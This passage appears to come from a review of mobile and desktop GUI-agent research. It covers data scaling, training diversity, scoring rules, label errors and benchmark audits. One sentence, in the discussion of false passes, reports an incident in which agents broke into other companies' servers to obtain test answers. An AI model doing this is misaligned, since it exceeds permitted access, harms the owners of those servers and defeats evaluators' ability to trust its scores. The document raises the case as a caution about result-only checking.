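In-domain accuracy rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of episodes. If N is the number of training episodes, a least-squares fit to the request-only scores gives:

- in-domain accuracy ≈ 17.8 + 12.9 log₁₀ N
- average accuracy on the three unseen sets ≈ 21.2 + 9.4 log₁₀ N

Ten times the data therefore adds about 13 points in-domain and 9 points on the unseen sets. Li and colleagues fitted similar lines, with R² values of 0.999 and 0.986 (1 would be a perfect fit), and extended them to estimate how much data an agent would need:

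| Target | Episodes needed, in-domain | Episodes needed, unseen sets |
|---|---|---|
| 95% step accuracy, with each step described | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 95% step accuracy, request only | 1 million | 60 million |
| 95% completion of five-step tasks, request only | 2 million | 150 million |

The last row uses the rough conversion from steps to tasks, which puts the required step accuracy at 99%. The 20 annotators who recorded AndroidControl in a year would need about 130 years to record 2 million episodes and almost 10,000 years to record 150 million. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone may not be enough for agents to do unfamiliar tasks reliably.

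The estimate of 150 million episodes is unreliable because it extends the line to 11,000 times the largest training set, where small changes in the fit make a large difference. The line above, for example, reaches 99% at about 200 million episodes. Scores on the unseen sets also flatten as the data grows, with successive tenfold increases from 10 episodes adding 11.9, 8.7 and 6.8 points. If each further tenfold increase added only 6.8 points, the agent would need more than 10 billion episodes to reach 99%. In-domain scores do not flatten in this way, so the estimate of 2 million is more reliable, although no straight line can continue past 100%.

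The experiment also used only one model, from 2023, which read text descriptions of screens. But the gap was even larger when Chai and colleagues trained an agent on AndroidControl's screenshots. That agent scored 58.3% in-domain and 39.4% on unseen apps.

The amount of data an agent needs has changed much more. *OpenMobile-2* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an agent on fewer than 12,000 recorded attempts, about as many as in AndroidControl, and added reinforcement learning tasks. The agent completes 79.9% of AndroidWorld's tasks, and training raised its SPA-Bench score from 31.9% to 59.6%. These tests aren't comparable with AndroidControl's, but the trend measured for PaLM 2S plainly doesn't apply to a developer who starts from a 2026 model.

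The scaling experiment doesn't vary the diversity of the training data independently of its quantity. A random sample of 5 episodes covers at most 5 apps, while the full training set covers 769. Apps, instructions and episodes all increase together, so the experiment can't show whether 1,000 episodes from 500 apps would teach an agent more than 1,000 episodes from 10 apps.

### Replacing recordings with screen descriptions

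Chai and colleagues trained one agent on AndroidControl alone. They trained a second on the same amount of data, but replaced 30% of the AndroidControl data with examples from AMEX that show where the elements on a screen are and what they do. These examples contain no recorded tasks. A third agent received all the data of both types.

Step accuracy with only the request was:

| Training data | Examples | In-domain | Unseen apps | Unseen tasks | Unseen categories | Overall |
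|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | 178,000 | 58.3% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 40.6% | 49.8% |
| 70% of AndroidControl, 10% of AMEX's screen data | 178,000 | 60.4% | 43.4% | 59.3% | 41.7% | 52.8% |
| All of AndroidControl and AMEX's screen data | 712,000 | 70.5% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The exchange raised overall accuracy by 3 points, and by about 2 points when the agent also received step descriptions. AndroidControl's scaling results help explain why giving up the original episodes did so little harm. The in-domain scaling trend for PaLM 2S implies that dropping 30% of the episodes would lower accuracy by only about 2 points. Once a dataset is large, more examples of the same kind add little, but a different kind can still help.

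This test rules out the amount of data as the cause of the gain, but it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The replacement data differs from AndroidControl in the kind of task, the apps, the screens and the quality of the labels, which people had checked. Some of AndroidControl's unseen apps may also be among AMEX's 192 apps, in which case they were no longer new to the agent.

The gains were larger on unseen apps (4 points) and unseen tasks (7 points) than in-domain (2 points), which fits the idea that learning what elements do helps in new settings. But the gain on unseen categories was only 1 point. The high scores on unseen tasks are also odd, because PaLM 2S did about equally well on all three unseen sets. Each mixture was trained only once, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

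Chai and colleagues also tested agents on AMEX tasks in nine apps. An agent trained on Android in the Wild scored 45.6%. One trained on AMEX scored 69.3%, although its training data excluded those apps.

The agent trained on Android in the Wild scored 32.1% on AMEX's Gmail tasks, its lowest result in any of the nine apps. Its training data had many recordings from Gmail and other Google apps, but they covered just 306 instructions. The agent trained on AMEX's other apps scored 63.7% on the Gmail tasks. Training on an app evidently doesn't ensure good results in it if the recordings cover few tasks.

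The comparison exaggerates this, because the AMEX agent had learned from the same annotators' habits and from recent app versions, while Android in the Wild shows older versions. Agents trained on AMEX also did badly on Android in the Wild, scoring 56.2% against 76.3% for an agent trained on that dataset.

### More apps in the same amount of data

OpenMobile-2 comes closest to testing the effect of diversity directly. Yan and colleagues kept the training set at about 2,000 recorded attempts and increased the number of apps from 15 to 53. The share of tasks in unseen apps that the agent completed on its first try rose from 60.7% to 67.5%.

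The agent did better in new apps after training on the broad version, even though that version had only 38 recordings per app, compared with about 133 in the narrow one. As a very rough comparison, PaLM 2S gained 6.8 points of step accuracy on AndroidControl's unseen sets when its training data grew from 1,000 episodes to 10,000. More apps also bring more kinds of task and screen, so comparing the two versions doesn't show which of these helped the agent. A larger set of apps is also more likely to include one that resembles an app in the test.

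Desktop evidence points the same way but is weaker. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, drew training data in four ways from a pool of 111,862 machine-made recordings. They trained UI-TARS 7B for about 700 steps each time and tested it on OSWorld:

| Selection of training data | OSWorld success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 26.3% |
| No attempt at diversity | 27.3% |
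| Balanced by combination of apps | 30.9% |
| Balanced by types of action | 24.9% |
| Balanced by apps, then by actions | 25.5% |

Jung and colleagues conclude that coverage of app combinations matters most. But the gain over unbalanced data is 3.6 points, or about 13 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, and the 95% margin of error on that difference is around 6 points if the two runs are independent. The selection in the last row also balanced app combinations but scored lower than unbalanced data, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

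*SoftwareGym* (2026) trained an agent on 182 artificial programs and used no recordings from OSWorld's own applications. The share of OSWorld tasks that the agent completed in at least one of three attempts still rose from 41.4% to 57.0%. Skills learned in varied artificial programs can therefore transfer to real ones, but the experiment didn't compare training on many programs with training on few.

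None of these experiments varies the number of instructions while keeping the set of apps fixed. Doing so would show how much the repetition in a dataset like Android in the Wild reduces an agent's performance.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as by completing the task. The agent doesn't have to copy a recorded sequence of actions, and it sees the screens that its own mistakes lead to. This might teach skills that transfer better, although an agent that practises the same few tasks can still memorize them.

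*SecAgent* (2026) reports a small test with Chinese phone apps, using one version of the training data that left out four apps and another that included them. When the four apps were left out, adding reinforcement fine-tuning to imitation gave better results in all four than imitation alone. In one of them, the social app Rednote, step accuracy reached 97.6% with no training in that app.

Adding recordings from the missing apps still helped agents trained by imitation a great deal, raising their whole-task accuracy by 33.4% in the video app Bilibili and by 37.5% in Baidu Maps. Four apps are too few to show how large the advantage of reinforcement learning is in general.

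*UI-Mate* (2026), a report from a Tencent team, also suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for broad data. The team tried training the agent more on its weak areas and giving more credit to the steps that decided the outcome. Both methods often cut the number of training updates by more than half, but neither consistently raised the final success rate. The team attributes the remaining limits mainly to the coverage and quality of the data.

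### Choosing what to train on

Developers who want varied data have to decide whether variety in users' tasks or in a program's functions matters more. Sampling what people do gives many everyday tasks but few examples of rarely used functions. Covering every function of a program fills those gaps, but much of the training may then be on tasks hardly anyone asks for.

UI-Mate combines narrow and varied training data. Its tasks come from existing datasets, real documents and websites, operations that earlier agents failed at, and the functions listed in each program's specifications. UI-Mate deliberately favours everyday office work, then uses a "capability tree" to find gaps. The tree divides each application into broad capabilities, then into individual operations, with a separate branch for work across applications.

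The system places each training task in the tree. It generates more tasks for operations that have too few, and gives tasks less weight in training when their operation has too many. If an operation has plenty of tasks but agents rarely succeed at them, the team suspects that the tasks or their environments are broken. The team balances task length separately, because short tasks are easy to produce and would otherwise outnumber long ones.

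Success on tasks involving several applications was 15.5 points higher when the training data was balanced by capability. The team calls this evidence correlational, because the balancing also added data on such tasks and the comparison doesn't isolate the tree's effect.

UI-Mate's training environments also vary independently of the instructions. The software changes the wallpaper, desktop layout, application settings and sidebar positions, which makes remembered positions less useful. It also uses real files where possible. On office tasks, these were about six times as large as generated files, and agents took an average of 58.4 steps with them and 38.5 without. A dataset with varied instructions can therefore still be too easy if all its spreadsheets are small and tidy.

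AgentNet, the OpenCUA project's dataset, is one of UI-Mate's sources of tasks. It contains about 22,500 recordings of people using three desktop operating systems. Jung and colleagues found that training UI-TARS 7B on these recordings lowered its OSWorld success rate from 26.3% to 8–10%, while training it on their own ProCUA data raised the rate to 45.0%. They blame the drop on AgentNet's narrow range of tasks, its lack of complex work across applications, and errors by annotators.

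Diversity is only one possible explanation. Of the ProCUA recordings that Jung and colleagues profiled, 73.9% also use a single application. Some ProCUA tasks start from OSWorld's own example configurations, and nearly half of the labelled recordings involve the LibreOffice programs that feature heavily in OSWorld. ProCUA's recordings are also longer, averaging about 30 steps compared with fewer than 20 in AgentNet.

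The format of the data may matter as well. Early in training on ProCUA, the agent's score also fell, to 11.7%, before recovering. OpenCUA's own 7B model, trained on AgentNet, scores 25.0% on OSWorld, so the recordings can produce a working agent. But the experiment shows that more human data can make an existing agent worse. Jung and colleagues still used AgentNet's instructions as style examples when they generated their own tasks.

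Other developers have sought variety on a much larger scale. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes 45,049 recordings made from video tutorials, covering 5,696 applications and 2,349 web domains. That is fewer than six recordings per application or site on average, compared with about 18 per app in AndroidControl. Tutorials presumably reflect what people want help with, which may differ from what they would delegate to an agent. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) adds scientific, engineering and creative software, including little-used programs, as well as imitations of popular web services.

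### Exploring an app before using it

Even broad training data will leave out some apps. An agent could learn about a new app when it needs to use it, as a person does by looking around before starting a task. *GUI-Xplore* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with exploration videos of 312 apps. An automated tool explored 207 of the apps and people explored the other 105, for an average of about 22 minutes per app. The goal was to reach as many screens as possible, not to complete a particular task.

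Xplore-Agent turns a video into a graph of which actions lead from one screen to another. To build the graph, it picks out the frames where an action starts or ends, describes each screen in text, and groups screens with the same function. A GPT model then receives the graph together with the request. The agent therefore gets its knowledge of routes between screens from the video, and its training only has to provide general skills.

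Sun and colleagues tested Xplore-Agent on 500 actions in 20 apps and made sure none of the action sequences appeared in the videos. The agent got 30.4% of steps right, compared with 15.8% for CogAgent, the best earlier agent, and 4.0% for GPT without the rest of the system.

The improvement can't be credited to the videos alone, because the agents use different models and methods, and Xplore-Agent wasn't tested without a video. The success rate is still very low. By the rough conversion from steps to tasks, an agent with 30.4% step accuracy would complete about one in 400 five-step tasks.

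## Scoring rules and labelling errors

An agent's score can change while its actions stay the same, because researchers have to decide which actions count as correct. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *MobiBench*, tested M3A, an agent running on GPT-4.1, on 105 AndroidWorld tasks and measured its success in four ways:

| Setting | What counts as success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded screens | The one recorded action at every step | 16.2% |
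| Recorded screens | Any of several valid actions at every step | 34.0% |
| Live phone | AndroidWorld's scripts approve the result | 30.6% |
| Live phone | Human judges approve the run | 32.3% |

Changing only the list of accepted actions doubled the score on the recorded screens. A scoring rule can therefore miss half of an agent's successes if it is too strict, or count failures as successes if it is too lenient.

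### Wrong actions that count as correct

The matching rules for Android in the Wild are lenient. Rawles and colleagues count a tap as correct if it is within 14% of screen distance from the human's tap, or if both taps fall inside the same box. Software detects text and icons in the screenshot, puts a box around each, and enlarges the box to 240% of its size. Two scrolls match if they follow the same axis, so scrolling up counts as correct where the human scrolled down. Some tolerance is necessary because the detection is noisy and people rarely tap the exact centre of a button.

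Suppose a phone's screen is 1,080 pixels wide, and an email app shows "Archive" and "Delete" icons with their centres 126 pixels apart. If the rule measures distance against the screen's width, the tolerance is 151 pixels. An agent that taps the centre of "Delete" when the human tapped the centre of "Archive" is therefore within the tolerance, and its step counts as correct even though it deletes the message.

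The box rule can accept mistakes that the distance rule rejects. Take two side-by-side labels, "Cancel order" and "Confirm order", each 260 pixels wide, with centres 300 pixels apart. If each side of the box grows to 240% of its original length, the box around "Confirm order" becomes 624 pixels wide and extends 312 pixels either side of its centre. A tap on the middle of "Cancel order" would then fall inside it.

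*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) still uses the 14% tolerance, as a share of the screen's width, to judge where agents tap in AndroidControl. For step success, however, it requires the tap to land inside the target's box. The tap on "Delete" would therefore count as an accurate tap but a failed step.

An even looser measure checks only the type of action. In *AndroidLens* (2025), UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 94.5% on taps by this measure, but 62.3% when the whole action had to match.

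Researchers can also raise a score by leaving out steps. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) ignores any step where the agent predicts an action that the benchmark doesn't support. If an agent gets 60 of 100 steps right and predicts an unsupported action on 10 others, its score rises from 60% to 67%. When Im and colleagues left out the steps that open an app and end the task, the success rate of GUI-OWL 7B rose from 0% to 36.2%, and that of UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 7.7% to 32.1%. This helped them find where small models fail, but a user needs an agent that can open the app and stop when it has finished.

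### Correct actions that count as wrong

Annotators found an average of 2.95 valid actions per step across the 508 tasks in MobiBench. For example, a person searching for a flight might type a destination, tap a search button or follow a shortcut to suggested trips.

Most static datasets accept only one action at each step, even when several are valid, and this can rank agents in the wrong order. *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes a screen with three possible actions: the recorded one, a valid alternative and a mistake. Suppose one agent chooses the recorded action half the time and the alternative otherwise, while another chooses the recorded action 60% of the time and makes the mistake otherwise. The first agent scores 50% and the second 60%, although the first never makes a mistake.

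Rawles and colleagues checked their scoring by having people judge BC-history's live runs on GoogleApps tasks, with about 87 episodes for each way of splitting the data. An episode passed only if every action was correct and the agent reached the goal. The true completion rate was higher than the automatic complete-match score, which is the share of episodes in which every action matches the recording. One reason is that an app's own back button often does the same thing as the phone's but is in a different place. Rawles and colleagues therefore treat the automatic complete-match score as a lower bound. Step accuracy, the figure most papers report, may not be a lower bound, because the generous tap rules could raise it.

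Accepting more actions fixes part of the problem. Im and colleagues report that their method agrees with human judges 94.7% of the time, but this figure only compares the overall success rates of 34.0% and 32.3%, not whether the method and the judges passed the same tasks. The overall rates are close partly because errors cancel out. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, M3A scored 47.9% by their method and 17.4% according to the judges. Even the single-path score, 29.2%, was higher than the judges' score. After every step, the software returns the agent to the recorded route, which is usually the shortest, so an agent that picked a longer route never has to finish it.

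Zhan and colleagues instead recorded several complete routes for each of ElderBench's offline tasks and combined them into a graph, joining routes at the screens they shared. An agent succeeds if its actions follow a path through the graph to the end. Their tolerance for taps is 50 pixels, a third of the tolerance in the email example.

### AndroidControl-Curated

Strict matching and wrong labels may both have lowered scores on AndroidControl. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, tried to correct both.

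They first changed the scoring rule so that a tap is correct if it lands anywhere in the smallest screen element containing the recorded point. The old rule required the tap to land at or very near that point, so it could reject a tap on the correct element. This problem probably arose when other researchers began testing agents that output coordinates, since Li and colleagues defined a tap by its target element and had their agent choose that element from a list.

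Leung and colleagues then looked for faulty items by selecting those that Qwen3-VL-235B, Infi-GUI-R1 and GUI-R1 had all failed, assuming that three good agents are unlikely to all fail a sound item. A language model diagnosed each selected item and proposed a new instruction or a new correct action. People checked a large random sample of these corrections.

In one faulty item, the Artsy app already showed search results for literature art, but the recorded action was a pointless left swipe. In another, the recorded action was to type a search for a venison goulash recipe, and tapping the search bar first counted as an error.

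These are the scores on the harder part of the benchmark, after each stage:

| Model | Original | Box matching | Box matching and corrected items | Gain from matching | Gain from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5% | 49.4% | 54.4% | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3% | 53.2% | 57.5% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| Infi-GUI-R1 | 59.0% | 67.6% | 70.7% | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2% | 71.7% | 76.5% | 10.5 | 4.8 |
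| Magma-R1 | 57.6% | 69.1% | 75.3% | 11.5 | 6.2 |

About two thirds of the average gain came from the matching stage and one third from the corrections. For Qwen3-VL-235B, something besides the box rule must have changed at the matching stage. The rule affects only where a tap may land, but the model's accuracy in choosing the type of action rose from 67.3% to 82.9%, while its accuracy in locating targets rose only from 78.3% to 79.9%. As expected, the other four models gained 12 to 19 points in locating targets and about 2 points or less in choosing the type of action. A different prompt or a different way of reading Qwen's answers might explain its jump in action-type accuracy.

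Leung and colleagues define success rate as the share of whole tasks completed, but their numbers only make sense as step accuracy. GPT-4o located none of its targets correctly, yet its reported success rate is 20.8%. By their definition, it would have completed a fifth of the tasks without one correct tap. If 76.5% is step accuracy, the rough conversion gives a completion rate of 26% for five-step tasks. That is a big improvement on the 9% implied by the original score, but it doesn't support the conclusion that phone agents are close to practical use.

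The estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is flawed is also doubtful. Leung and colleagues classify 24.1% of samples as unclear, 8.1% as having several valid actions and 37.6% as wrongly labelled, about 70% in total. These are probably percentages of the reviewed samples. They can't be percentages of the whole benchmark, because only samples that all three models failed were reviewed, and Qwen passed 61.2% of the benchmark under the strictest scoring, which leaves at most 39%. If the reviewed samples made up about 30% of the benchmark, the flawed share is 70% of 30%, or about 21%.

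Some corrections also made the task easier. One request asked for inspiration from a particular artist's literature on DeviantArt. The corrected version tells the agent to explore the "Daily Deviations" section, which reveals part of the route.

Leung and colleagues trained their own 3-billion-parameter model, Magma-R1, on 2,400 selected samples for about $60 of computing. They compare it with Infi-GUI-R1, which learned from more than 31,000 original AndroidControl samples, and conclude that data quality matters more than quantity. Magma-R1 leads by 1.5 points with box matching and by 4.6 after the corrections, but it trails by 1.4 points on the original benchmark. Magma-R1's training method also differed, with partial rewards for near misses and a more even mix of actions. Its samples came from the corrected benchmark, so it may have learned the style of the new labels. Still, matching a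 model trained on far more data is impressive.

### Reviewing only the failures

Qwen3-VL-235B, Infi-GUI-R1 and GUI-R1 had failed every item under review, so correcting the labels could turn failures into passes but could hardly lower these models' scores. Leung and colleagues then reported the same models' scores on the corrected benchmark.

This could also favour them over other models. If Qwen happened to pass a flawed item, nobody reviewed it, so a model that had been unfairly failed on it did not have its score corrected. The results show no clear sign of this advantage. The Qwen, Infi-GUI-R1 and GUI-R1 models gained 3 to 5 points from the corrections. Magma-R1, which had no part in the selection, gained 6, but it was trained on corrected samples, so the comparison is unreliable.

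A symmetric audit would review passed items in the same way. It might find vague requests where the agent guessed the recorded action by luck, or wrong labels that the agent happened to match. Leung and colleagues say that the faulty labels taught agents incorrect behaviour. This implies that such matches exist, because an agent that learned the annotators' mistakes would receive credit for repeating them.

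Before the corrections, Qwen passed 71.7% of the items. If 6.7% of those passes were wrong, removing them would cancel its 4.8-point gain. The true rate may well be lower, because an agent is unlikely to match a senseless label by chance. Checking a random sample of 500 passed items would estimate the rate to within about 2 points.

### Audits of live benchmarks

The scripts that check results on live benchmarks make mistakes too. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures:

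| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Wrongly rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) |

By this count, 15.3% of the failures were not the agent's fault (95% confidence interval: 10% to 22%). In WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was marked as failing because the scoring script checked for different text. One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

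The count depends on the reviewer. Two language models and two groups of people judged 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed, and their individual estimates ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The category of broken tasks is also debatable because it includes searches that ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and agents will encounter CAPTCHAs in ordinary use too.

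If 10.7% of failures are really successes, an agent with a reported score of 50% should have scored about 55%, and one with 80% should have scored about 82%. But Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they reviewed only failures, and some passes may also be wrong. If 2.7% of the second agent's passes were really failures, that would cancel the correction to its score.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked every run that the scripts had passed on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, and found no false passes. But two reviewers agreed that 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures should have passed. Correcting these would raise its score from 55.9% to about 65%. In one case, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it and wrote "Mount Huashan", which wasn't on the list of accepted names. In another, it changed the browser's language to Korean with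 a typed command instead of through the menus.

This is good evidence that OSWorld's scripts understated that agent's ability. But more capable agents may produce another kind of false pass. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI incident in which agents broke into other companies' servers to get the answers to a test. A script that checks only the result would accept those answers.

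On the web, false passes are common. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts judge 1,302 runs by four models, whether the benchmarks had passed or failed them. The table combines their results with the breakdown by benchmark in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025). The last column shows how many runs the scripts passed for every 100 that the experts considered successful:

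| Benchmark | Script passes that experts rejected | Expert-judged successes that scripts missed | Script passes per 100 expert-judged successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 75.0% | 87.5% | 50 |
| VisualWebArena | 14.8% | 41.8% | 68 |
| WebArena | 21.0% | 46.2% | 68 |
| WorkArena | 0% | 8.1% | 92 |
| WorkArena++ | 16.7% | 61.5% | 46 |
| All | 16.2% | 44.1% | 67 |

About one in six of the attempts that the scripts marked as passed had actually failed. But the scripts wrongly failed far more attempts than they wrongly passed, so their scores were still about a third too low. Auditing only the failures would have made this underestimate look even larger, because it would have missed the false passes.

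The experts made mistakes as well. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert rechecked 30 of the better runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful, and rejected eight. In one, the task was to find a desktop screenshot and the agent chose a mobile one. If the same share of all the expert-judged successes were false, only 73 of every 100 would be correct, not far above the scripts' 67. Thirty runs are too few to settle this, but the scripts may be more accurate than they appear.

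Replacing the scripts with a language model can make the score too high instead of too low. Lù and colleagues' best GPT-4o judge passed 119 runs for every 100 that the experts considered successful. An agent with a 30% success rate according to the experts would score about 20% with the scripts and 36% with this judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges sometimes accept a run that meets only part of the request, or overlook a condition such as "cheapest". They also reject successful runs when the result isn't visible on the screen.

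### Subgoals and whole tasks

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't show how far an agent got before it failed. In *AndroidLens*, Mobile-Agent-E completed only 12.7% of tasks but got through 50.5% of a task on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed none but averaged 29.9%. Some newer benchmarks therefore give partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), for example, scores agents on about 27 checkpoints per task.

OSWorld-Pro divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, where the score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every subgoal that human annotators considered feasible. It completed 85.6% of the feasible subgoals.

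The difference between 75.7% and 83.4% doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring, because the tasks differ too. OSWorld-Pro's tasks use an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux. OSWorld-Pro also replaces OSWorld's scoring scripts with a language model that judges the whole run. Minimax M3's scores on the two benchmarks differ by 46 points (28.9% and 75.2%), and its score falls to 10.1% on the unfamiliar systems.

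A cleaner comparison is between the two measures on the same OSWorld-Pro runs:

| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 scores highest on whole tasks, and GPT-5.6-Luna scores highest on subgoals. The GPT models presumably tend to miss one or two subgoals in each task they fail, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 fail fewer tasks but miss more subgoals in each. The differences in the task column are small relative to the margin of error, which is about 5 points for each score with 305 tasks.

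The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, agrees with human annotators 94.1% of the time on whether a subgoal was completed, and a second person agrees 95.6% of the time. But a task has about nine subgoals, and one wrong verdict can change the result for the whole task. If the judge's errors were independent, about 43% of tasks would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster, so the real figure should be lower. Wang and colleagues tested the judge on single steps, subgoals and the share of subgoals completed in each task, but not on the all-or-nothing verdict behind the 75.7% figure.

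## How scores change on real apps and longer tasks

In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83% of the tasks in OSWorld but only 21% of those in its successor, OSWorld 2.0. The newer benchmark looks more like office work, but its tasks also take people about 48 times as long. A low score on a realistic-looking benchmark may reflect harder tasks, which aren't necessarily more typical of what people want done. To interpret the gap between two benchmarks, a reader has to know whether they differ in apps, task length, missing information, live content or scoring.

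### Phones: emulated and live apps

AndroidWorld scores are now too high to separate the best agents. A submitted score reached 97.4% in October 2025, the top of the range that Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) gives for the main benchmarks of 2024 and 2025. Scores can be much lower in commercial apps. For example, the OpenMobile-2 agent scores about 20 points lower on SPA-Bench than on AndroidWorld.

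MobileWorld and MobileWorld-Real are newer benchmarks than AndroidWorld. MobileWorld also uses an emulated phone and scripts that check results, but its tasks are longer and often involve several apps. MobileWorld-Real, which *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) introduces, runs on physical phones with live accounts. Its 409 tasks cover 104 apps used in China and come from the everyday needs of the people who wrote them. Agents encounter pop-ups, expired logins and permission requests, and some instructions leave out details that the agent has to ask for.

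The Alibaba team behind the report also tested models on AndroidDaily, a set of very common tasks on real phones:

| Model | MobileWorld (emulated) | MobileWorld-Real (live) | AndroidDaily (live, common tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | 82.1% | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 88.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% | 84.7% | 93.0% |
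| Qwen-UI-Agent 35B-A3B | 65.0% | 87.4% | 93.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 62.3% | 72.7% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.6% | 62.6% | 67.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 43.9% | 32.4% | 60.9% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | 17.1% | 33.0% | 61.7% |

The team argues that models which do well in simulation often fail on real devices. GUI-Owl fits that description, but the other nine models score an average of 16 points higher on the live apps than on the emulated phone. Gemini 3.1 Pro gains 28 points and moves from seventh place to fourth. Live apps may still be harder to operate than emulated ones, but MobileWorld's longer tasks evidently lower most models' scores more than live conditions do.

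Scoring on live phones also differs. Five language models judge each run, and the majority decides. Their verdicts matched those of experts on 92.8% of 666 runs. The team also excludes runs that fail because of the environment, such as an expired login, a network failure or a CAPTCHA. If an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, fails in 10 and is stopped by a CAPTCHA in the other 10, it scores 80 out of 90, or 89%, rather than 80%. People could often clear such obstacles themselves on their own phones, so which figure is fairer depends on whether they mind being interrupted.

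Qwen-UI-Agent's 92.2% may also overstate how well it would do in unfamiliar apps. Its developers trained it on more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps and built the benchmark on the same system. They kept the test tasks out of training, but the agent had probably practised in many of the apps used in the test.

Agents with similar scores on common tasks can also differ widely on other tasks. GELab-Zero-4B, a small model built for phones, beats Kimi K2.6 on AndroidDaily by 73.4% to 67.6%, but on MobileWorld-Real it scores 31.3%, half of Kimi's 62.6%. The two benchmarks differ in task length as well as in apps, so the reversal isn't purely an effect of unfamiliar apps. Still, a developer who tested only on AndroidDaily would have picked the weaker model for less routine tasks.

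### Harder tasks on the same phone

Task difficulty is easier to isolate if the phone and apps stay the same. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios*, did this with GMA, a benchmark of 300 tasks on an emulated phone. They adapted seven open-source projects into apps for messaging, music, food delivery, travel and similar uses, then wrote tasks at four levels:

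- Atomic tasks need one simple operation.
- Compositional tasks combine several operations.
- Cross-Application tasks carry information between apps.
- Realistic tasks are long workflows with many requirements.

The strongest of the eight models tested did well on Atomic tasks, but none of the eight completed more than 20% of the Realistic tasks. All the tasks ran on the same phone, so emulation can't explain the drop.

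Leading models complete under 20% of GMA's Realistic tasks and about 85–90% of MobileWorld-Real's everyday tasks. Both sets can reasonably be called realistic, since people do plan trips with a dozen constraints and also look up an address and save a café. Neither score shows how well models handle phone use in general without an estimate of how often people make each kind of request.

The software around a model also affects its score. Zhu and colleagues found that agents often did better when this software kept earlier screenshots, short descriptions of discarded ones, and a running list of what the task still required. The benefit was clearest on demanding tasks and varied between models. An agent can therefore score low on long tasks partly because its software keeps too little information from earlier steps.

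### Realism against repeatability

Two agents can face different tests in a live app even if they receive the same instruction. In one example from *APPSim-Bench*, an app's search suggestions differ between devices, which may give one agent an easier route. In another, a task depends on the state of a shopping cart, which varies between runs. Recommendations, advertisements and account history have similar effects, so a gap of a few points between agents may come from differences in the app.

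The benchmark therefore uses rebuilt versions of 17 popular apps, including WeChat, Amazon and Spotify. Developers specified each app's data and pages and supplied screenshots of the routes needed for the tasks. A coding agent wrote the app, and people then ran and corrected it. As in AndroidWorld, the software resets the apps before every test and a script checks the result. Some tasks require an answer, such as a price, either alone or along with a change in the app.

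The rebuilt apps reproduce only what the tasks need. They have no changing recommendations or advertisements, so a tendency to get stuck on pop-ups doesn't lower an agent's score. The best of 19 agents still completed only 50.3% of the 557 tasks, and 28.6% of the tasks were not completed by any agent, even though these omissions should probably make the benchmark easier than live apps.

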